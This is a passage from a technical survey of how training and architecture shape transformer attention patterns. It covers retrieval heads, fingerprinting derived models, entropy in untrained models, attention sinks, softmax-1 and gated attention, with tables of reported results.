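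Wu and colleagues conclude that large-scale pretraining creates the retrieval heads and that later, smaller-scale training changes them little. Their number can still change quite late in pretraining, however. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) counts retrieval heads at 45 checkpoints of a single OLMo-2 run. The model had about 100 until it had seen 2,014 billion tokens, after which the number rose to between 300 and 449. Two copies of this model with the same architecture, data and starting weights could therefore differ more than threefold in their number of retrieval heads just because one trained for longer.

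### Attention fingerprints and continued training

Developers who release a model's weights may want to recognise copies that others have modified. In *AttnDiff*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) identify such copies by how attention responds to a change in meaning. They use 60 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a statement that parallel lines "never" or "always" intersect. For each head, they subtract one prompt's attention matrix from the other's and summarise the difference with three numbers. They then use CKA to measure whether the same pairs of prompts produce similar changes in two models. The result doesn't depend on how the heads are numbered, and the models can have different layouts.

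For comparison, the researchers also computed fingerprints from ordinary attention matrices, without the subtraction. The table gives both scores relative to Llama-2-7B.

| Model | Relation to Llama-2-7B | Ordinary attention | Change in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance-7B | 5 million more tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 370 million more tokens | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| WizardMath-7B | 1.8 billion more tokens | 0.99 | 1.00 |
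| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 13 billion more tokens | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Code Llama 7B | 500 billion more tokens | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Llemma-7B | 700 billion more tokens | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B | Pruned | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3-8B | Separately trained | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| MPT-7B | Separately trained | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Separately trained | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Yi-6B | Separately trained | 0.25 | 0.04 |

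The ordinary scores are the most relevant to head maps. Up to 13 billion tokens of further training left them almost unchanged, which agrees with the earlier findings on fine-tuned models, but hundreds of billions of tokens lowered them substantially. Llemma descends from Llama-2-7B, but by this measure it is less similar to Llama-2-7B than Llama-3-8B is, even though Llama-3-8B has a different tokenizer, different data and fewer key-value heads.

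The length of the extra training may not be the only reason. Code Llama trained further mainly on code and Llemma mainly on mathematics, so the subject matter changed as well as the amount of training. Code Llama's published configuration also has a different base frequency for its rotary embeddings. Still, Sheared-LLaMA, which was pruned from Llama-2-7B to fewer layers and fewer heads per layer, kept a score of 0.98. For these models, long further training on new material changed ordinary attention more than pruning did.

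Scores based on the change in attention were about 0.99 or higher for every descendant in the table, including Llemma. A model's lineage can therefore still be detected from how its attention responds to a changed word, even when its attention patterns have moved far from the original model's.

The fingerprint separates related from unrelated models less cleanly than these examples suggest. In a larger test with 36 descendants and 33 unrelated models, a threshold of 0.25 identified all the descendants but, judging by the precision Zhang and colleagues report, also wrongly matched eight of the unrelated models. A threshold of 0.90 produced no false matches but missed some descendants.

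### Unrelated models with the same configuration

An ideal test would compare Llama-2-7B with separately trained models that have the same configuration. Yi-6B comes close, as its published configuration has the same width and the same number of layers and heads, but only 4 key-value heads per layer instead of 32. It has the lowest scores in the table by both measures, so sharing most of the configuration did not make it resemble Llama-2-7B.

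OpenLLaMA-2-7B has the same configuration as Llama-2-7B and would be a better comparison, but Zhang and colleagues compare it only with FuseLLM-7B, a merged model that draws on Llama-2-7B, OpenLLaMA and MPT-7B. FuseLLM's CKA score is 0.996 with Llama-2-7B and 0.795 with OpenLLaMA. For a fixed set of prompts, CKA is the cosine of an angle, and these scores correspond to angles of about 5 and 37 degrees. Llama-2-7B and OpenLLaMA could therefore be at most about 42 degrees apart, so their score would have to be at least about 0.74.

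That would suggest that two separately trained models with the same configuration respond similarly. But the same calculation fails for MPT-7B. Its score of 0.785 with FuseLLM implies a score of at least 0.73 with Llama-2-7B, but the reported score is 0.22. These numbers can't all come from the same models and prompts, so the OpenLLaMA figure isn't reliable evidence either. Running the 60 prompt pairs directly on Llama-2-7B, OpenLLaMA and Amber, which are all public, would settle the question.

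## Same training, different architecture

Comparing models with the same training but different architectures directly tests the effect of architecture. In the extreme case, the models are untrained, so only their architecture and random starting weights can shape their attention.

### Before training

A head's attention scores come from its query and key weights, which start out small and random. Suppose the scores in a row of N tokens follow a normal distribution with variance σ². For large N, the logarithm of the softmax's denominator is about log N + σ²/2, and the average score, weighted by attention, is about σ². Subtracting the average score from the logarithm gives the row's entropy, and dividing that by log N gives

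$$E \approx 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\log N}$$

Developers often draw the starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the model normalises token vectors before attention, σ² is then about 0.17 at a width of 1,024 and 0.67 at 2,048, which gives entropies of 0.99 and 0.95 on a text of 1,000 tokens. Qwen3 also normalises queries and keys, so σ² should start near 1 at any width, for an entropy of 0.93. In each case, all the heads of a model have nearly the same entropy, so the head map is almost flat.

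Rotary position embeddings don't change this, because rotating random queries and keys leaves them just as random. ALiBi does, because its distance penalty differs from head to head. In an untrained model with eight heads per layer, the attention entropy of the last of 1,000 tokens would rise from about 0.25 in the first head to 0.93 in the eighth, and the rise would be the same in every layer.

Even when attention is uniform, some positions have more influence than others. Under a causal mask, the first token contributes to every later token's average, and these averages feed into the next layer. The table shows how much each of three tokens contributes to the third token's vector in this case. In the last row, each layer keeps half of the token's own vector and takes the other half from attention.

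| Network | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention layer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two attention layers | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Two layers that each keep half of the old vector | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The middle token contributes least in the last row. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives this U-shape for long texts and many layers, and finds that it persists in pretrained networks. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that the causal mask favours early positions more strongly in deeper layers, and that position encodings such as RoPE partly offset this. In earlier theory, which considered attention alone, influence must collapse as depth grows without limit. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes the part of each vector that bypasses attention, and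 finds that the collapse then depends on the total amount by which attention mixes the tokens.

The mask also gives an untrained model information about word order. The average of the first 50 tokens is almost the same as the average of the first 51, so neighbouring tokens get similar vectors. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) scores how closely the similarity between tokens' vectors follows their nearness in the text. In one untrained model, the score rose from 0.39 before the first attention layer to at least 0.84 after it.

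Untrained models can differ in their predictions too. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave random token sequences to two small untrained models, one built like GPT-2 and one like Llama 2, with the same number of layers and heads and the same width. On sequences of 1,024 tokens, the GPT-2-style model predicted its most common token 5.2% of the time with one seed and 6.8% with another. The Llama-style model predicted its most common token only 0.07% of the time. The design affected how strongly the predictions favoured one token, and the seed determined which token that was.

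### Replacing parts of attention

Xue and colleagues trained models that have the same number of parameters, about 500 million, and differ only in how they compute attention. Each model has 24 layers, 14 heads per layer and a width of 896. Training used up to 15 billion tokens of the same text. Each design has one version that uses the new mechanism in every layer and a hybrid version that uses it only in the odd-numbered layers, with ordinary attention in the rest.

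| Source of the attention weights | Perplexity, every layer | Perplexity, hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 38.1 | – |
| Ordinary queries and keys, with a polynomial in place of the exponential | 47.9 | 39.4 |
| Queries and keys from the tokens' starting vectors | 79.9 | 38.7 |
| Queries and keys from one fixed text | 79.1 | 38.5 |
| Queries and keys from fixed random vectors | 84.8 | 39.3 |
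| One score per token, from its own query and key | Over 9,000 | 39.4 |
| None: each token attends only to itself | 993.5 | 45.8 |

The researchers compared attention in each layer using several scores, including entropy, the weight on the first token and the weight on nearby tokens. They also measured concentration, which is high when a few tokens receive most of the weight, and head diversity, which is how much the weights differ between heads in the same layer.

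The polynomial and fixed-text models had head scores closest to the ordinary model's in all layers. This is surprising for the fixed-text model because its attention matrices are the same for every text, so its heads can't shift attention to relevant words. Similar scores by layer are therefore weak evidence that two models use attention in the same way.

Other designs changed the pattern much more. When each token had only one score, heads had very low entropy and high diversity, and most put nearly all their weight on a few tokens in the middle of the text. In the last layers, some pre-softmax scores exceeded 1,000 in magnitude. A gap of ten between two scores gives one token about 22,000 times the weight of the other, so scores this large concentrate almost all the weight on a few tokens. When queries and keys were computed from the tokens' starting vectors, the model actively mixed tokens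 only from about the seventh layer on, and its middle layers were very similar to one another.

A layer's behaviour also depends on the layers around it. In the hybrid version of the one-score design, the ordinary layers behaved much as they did in the ordinary model. The other layers specialised. Some sent most of their attention to the first token and some spread it almost evenly, and the scores in these layers stayed below ten before the softmax. In the hybrid version of the random-vector model, the top layers concentrated their attention less and put less weight on the first token than when every layer used random vectors.

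Smaller design choices can also matter. Xue and colleagues also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 architecture from scratch with the one-score mechanism in every layer. This time training worked, though perplexity was higher than with ordinary attention (67.3 compared with 27.6). They attribute the success to Qwen3's normalisation of queries and keys, which stops the scores from growing so large.

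These experiments show that the attention mechanism can change the layer profile when the data stay the same. They are weaker evidence for the exact size of the changes, because the researchers rescaled entropy, concentration and diversity to a common range and don't report how much these measures vary between seeds. Most of the designs also differ more from ordinary attention than Llama does from Qwen3.

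### Head count and the odds of learning a pattern

Changing the number of heads is a milder intervention. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how the number of heads affects learning, using two artificial tasks for which they knew the correct attention pattern.

In the linear-map task, a model reads 16 random bits and predicts 16 new ones. Each new bit depends on three particular old bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. To predict it, the model has to attend to those three bits and ignore the other 13. The basic model has one layer of eight heads and a width of 128.

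The error stayed flat for long stretches and then fell suddenly each time the model learned the pattern for one new bit. During one of these falls, the entropy of two heads dropped together as they learned to attend to the right bits. Models trained with different seeds learned the patterns in different orders and at different times. When the researchers raised the attention scores of the correct bits, the model learned the task almost at once, so finding the pattern was the difficult part.

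Longer inputs made the patterns harder to learn. With eight bits, the model could learn any pattern. With 16, it struggled when each new bit depended on about half the earlier ones. With 32, it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps except patterns that used a single bit or all of them.

The other task is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes in steps. One of 256 rules determines each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours, and the model has to infer the rule from earlier steps. A four-layer model learned this easily with short rows but made no progress in 10,000 training steps with rows of 512 cells. As in the first task, raising the scores of the correct cells removed the difficulty.

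Models with more heads of the same dimension reached a lower final error on both tasks. Adding heads also makes the model wider, so in another test the researchers fixed the width at 128 and varied the number of heads from 1 to 128. With 128 heads of dimension 1, the model still learned the linear map quickly. It learned the cellular automaton much more slowly than models with fewer, larger heads, probably because a head of dimension 1 can't carry enough information about the rule.

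Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a useful pattern on its own, so more heads make a success more likely. If each head independently had a 10% chance of finding a pattern, the chance that at least one would find it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^H$$

which is 57% for 8 heads and 81% for 16. Real heads learn together, so the formula is only an illustration. More layers, by contrast, made the linear map harder. A one-layer model solved it reliably, while models with 8 or 12 layers failed to do so in 10,000 steps.

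The ten seeds of each Pythia size from 14M to 410M show similar randomness in real language models. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue a repeated sequence of digits, while all ten runs at 160M and at 410M did, at different points in training. The researchers also copied attention matrices from the checkpoint just after a model learned a task into the checkpoint before it. Replacing the matrices of only 16 heads recovered most of the improvement.

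The Pythia sizes differ in more than head count, so these runs don't isolate its effect. But together with the artificial tasks, they suggest that architecture determines how likely a model is to learn a pattern, while the individual run determines when the pattern appears and in which heads.

### What causes the attention sink

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested how training and architecture affect the attention sink in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. They trained many versions of a 60-million-parameter Llama-style model with ten layers of eight heads. They counted a head as a sink head if it gave the first token more than 0.3 of its attention on average over texts of 64 tokens. A head that attends evenly gives the first token only 0.07, so an untrained model has essentially no sink heads.

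Each row of the table changes one part of the default setup.

| Part changed | Change | Sink heads on first token | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Default | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Training | Learning rate doubled | 32.2% | 3.70 |
| Training | Learning rate cut to a quarter | 2.9% | 3.92 |
| Training | The same, with four times as many steps | 6.3% | 3.67 |
| Training | No weight decay | 15.2% | 3.72 |
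| Training | Weight decay five times as strong | 41.1% | 3.80 |
| Architecture | No position encoding | 20.4% | 3.81 |
| Architecture | ALiBi instead of rotary embeddings | 20.8% | 3.71 |
| Architecture | Learned position vectors instead of rotary embeddings | 33.1% | 3.79 |
| Architecture | Four heads per layer | 10.7% | 3.74 |
| Architecture | One head per layer | 19.5% | 3.78 |
| Architecture | Extra learned key with a value of zero | 0.0% | 3.72 |
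| Architecture | Sigmoid attention without normalisation | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Architecture | Sigmoid attention with normalisation | 30.2% | 3.74 |

The learning rate affects how many heads become sink heads, even among models that predict text well. A model trained at a quarter of the default rate for four times as many steps ended with a lower error than the default model but about a third as many sink heads. The amount of data also affects the number. With the same number of training steps but only 50 or 100 million unique tokens instead of 5 billion, under 1% of heads became sink heads.

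Ordinary architectural choices, such as the position encoding and the number of heads, also changed the share but never removed the sink. Some of these differences may be due to chance. For example, a model with one head per layer has only ten heads, so 19.5% is about two of them.

Two of the architectural changes removed the sink from the first token. The first adds a learned key with a value of zero. Attention can go to this key instead, and it served as the sink for 73.3% of heads. The second, sigmoid attention, turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 without requiring the weights in a row to sum to one. Restoring the normalisation brought the sink back, so the sigmoid itself did not prevent it. In models with a billion parameters, switching from softmax to unnormalised sigmoid attention reduced the share of sink heads from 45.1% to 2.5%. To compare the sigmoid models with the others,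 Gu and colleagues rescaled each row to sum to one before counting.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, made a smaller change that they call softmax-1, which adds 1 to the softmax's denominator:

$$A_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{1 + \sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here z_j is the attention score of token j. If three tokens all have a score of -5, ordinary softmax still gives each a weight of 0.33, but softmax-1 gives each only 0.007. A head using softmax-1 can therefore give every token almost no weight. In GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters and otherwise identical training, replacing softmax with softmax-1 reduced average attention to the first token from 46% to 4% without harming the models' predictions.

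Kaul and colleagues also counted how often the first token received the largest weight, across all reading tokens and heads. With ordinary softmax, it did so in 53% of cases in the GPT-2-style model but only 10.5% in a Llama-2-style model of about the same size, trained on the same dataset. Changing the optimiser lowered the GPT-2 figure to 42%, while softmax-1 lowered it to 2%. Results differed far more between the two standard designs than between the two optimisers, although the two designs may have used different tokenizers.

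### Why the sink is usually on the first token

Under a causal mask, the first token is the only one that every token can attend to. When Kaul and colleagues removed the mask among the first ten tokens, the fifth token became the sink instead. The training data can also move the sink. Gu and colleagues kept the mask and replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell to 2.0%, and 14.1% had one on the second. When they put the same token in third place in every text, 69.6% of heads had a sink on it.

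A model must also be able to distinguish the first token from the others. Under uniform attention, the first token receives its own value unchanged, while the tenth receives an average of ten values, which has about a tenth of the variance if the values are independent. Li and colleagues link the sink to this kind of difference between positions and call the sink a byproduct of the architecture, not a learned strategy. That difference may explain why the first token stands out, but the sink appeared only after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps in the default runs of Gu and colleagues.

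Texts that repeat one token show how position encoding affects a model's ability to distinguish the first token. With rotary embeddings, all tokens in such a text have the same vector within each layer, because attention averages identical values. The first token therefore doesn't stand out, and in Llama-2-7B, which uses rotary embeddings, the share of sink heads fell from 92% on ordinary text to zero. In GPT-2 XL, which learns a vector for each position, 62% of heads were still sink heads. When Gu and colleagues swapped its first and fifth position vectors, the sink moved to the fifth token in 58% of heads.

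### Gated attention

Softmax normalisation doesn't always produce a strong sink. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept ordinary softmax attention and the causal mask but added a gate after each head. The gate multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the reading token's vector. This lets a head contribute almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to.

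Several kinds of gate were compared in models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token. Each model was trained on 400 billion tokens.

| Gate | Average attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Separate gate for each number in a head's output | 4.8% |
| One gate per head | 7.3% |
| Same gates for every head | 30.1% |
| Gates on the values, before attention mixes them | 29.7% |
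| Gates that don't depend on the text | 36.4% |
| Gates that can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% |

The two best designs let each head reduce its output to nearly zero, depending on the query token. A gate that can't go below one half leaves the sink almost unchanged. These results support the view that heads use the sink as a null position. One gate per head adds only 1.6 million parameters, so they are unlikely to explain the result.

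The same change could alter an entropy map considerably. In one layer, average attention to the first token fell from 83% to 4%. If a head showed this drop on a text of 1,000 tokens and spread the rest of its attention evenly both times, its normalised entropy would rise from 0.24 to 0.98. Qiu and colleagues measured first-token attention, not entropy, and the real increase is probably smaller because heads seldom spread the rest evenly. But two models with the same layers, heads and training data could still have very different maps because only one of them has gates.
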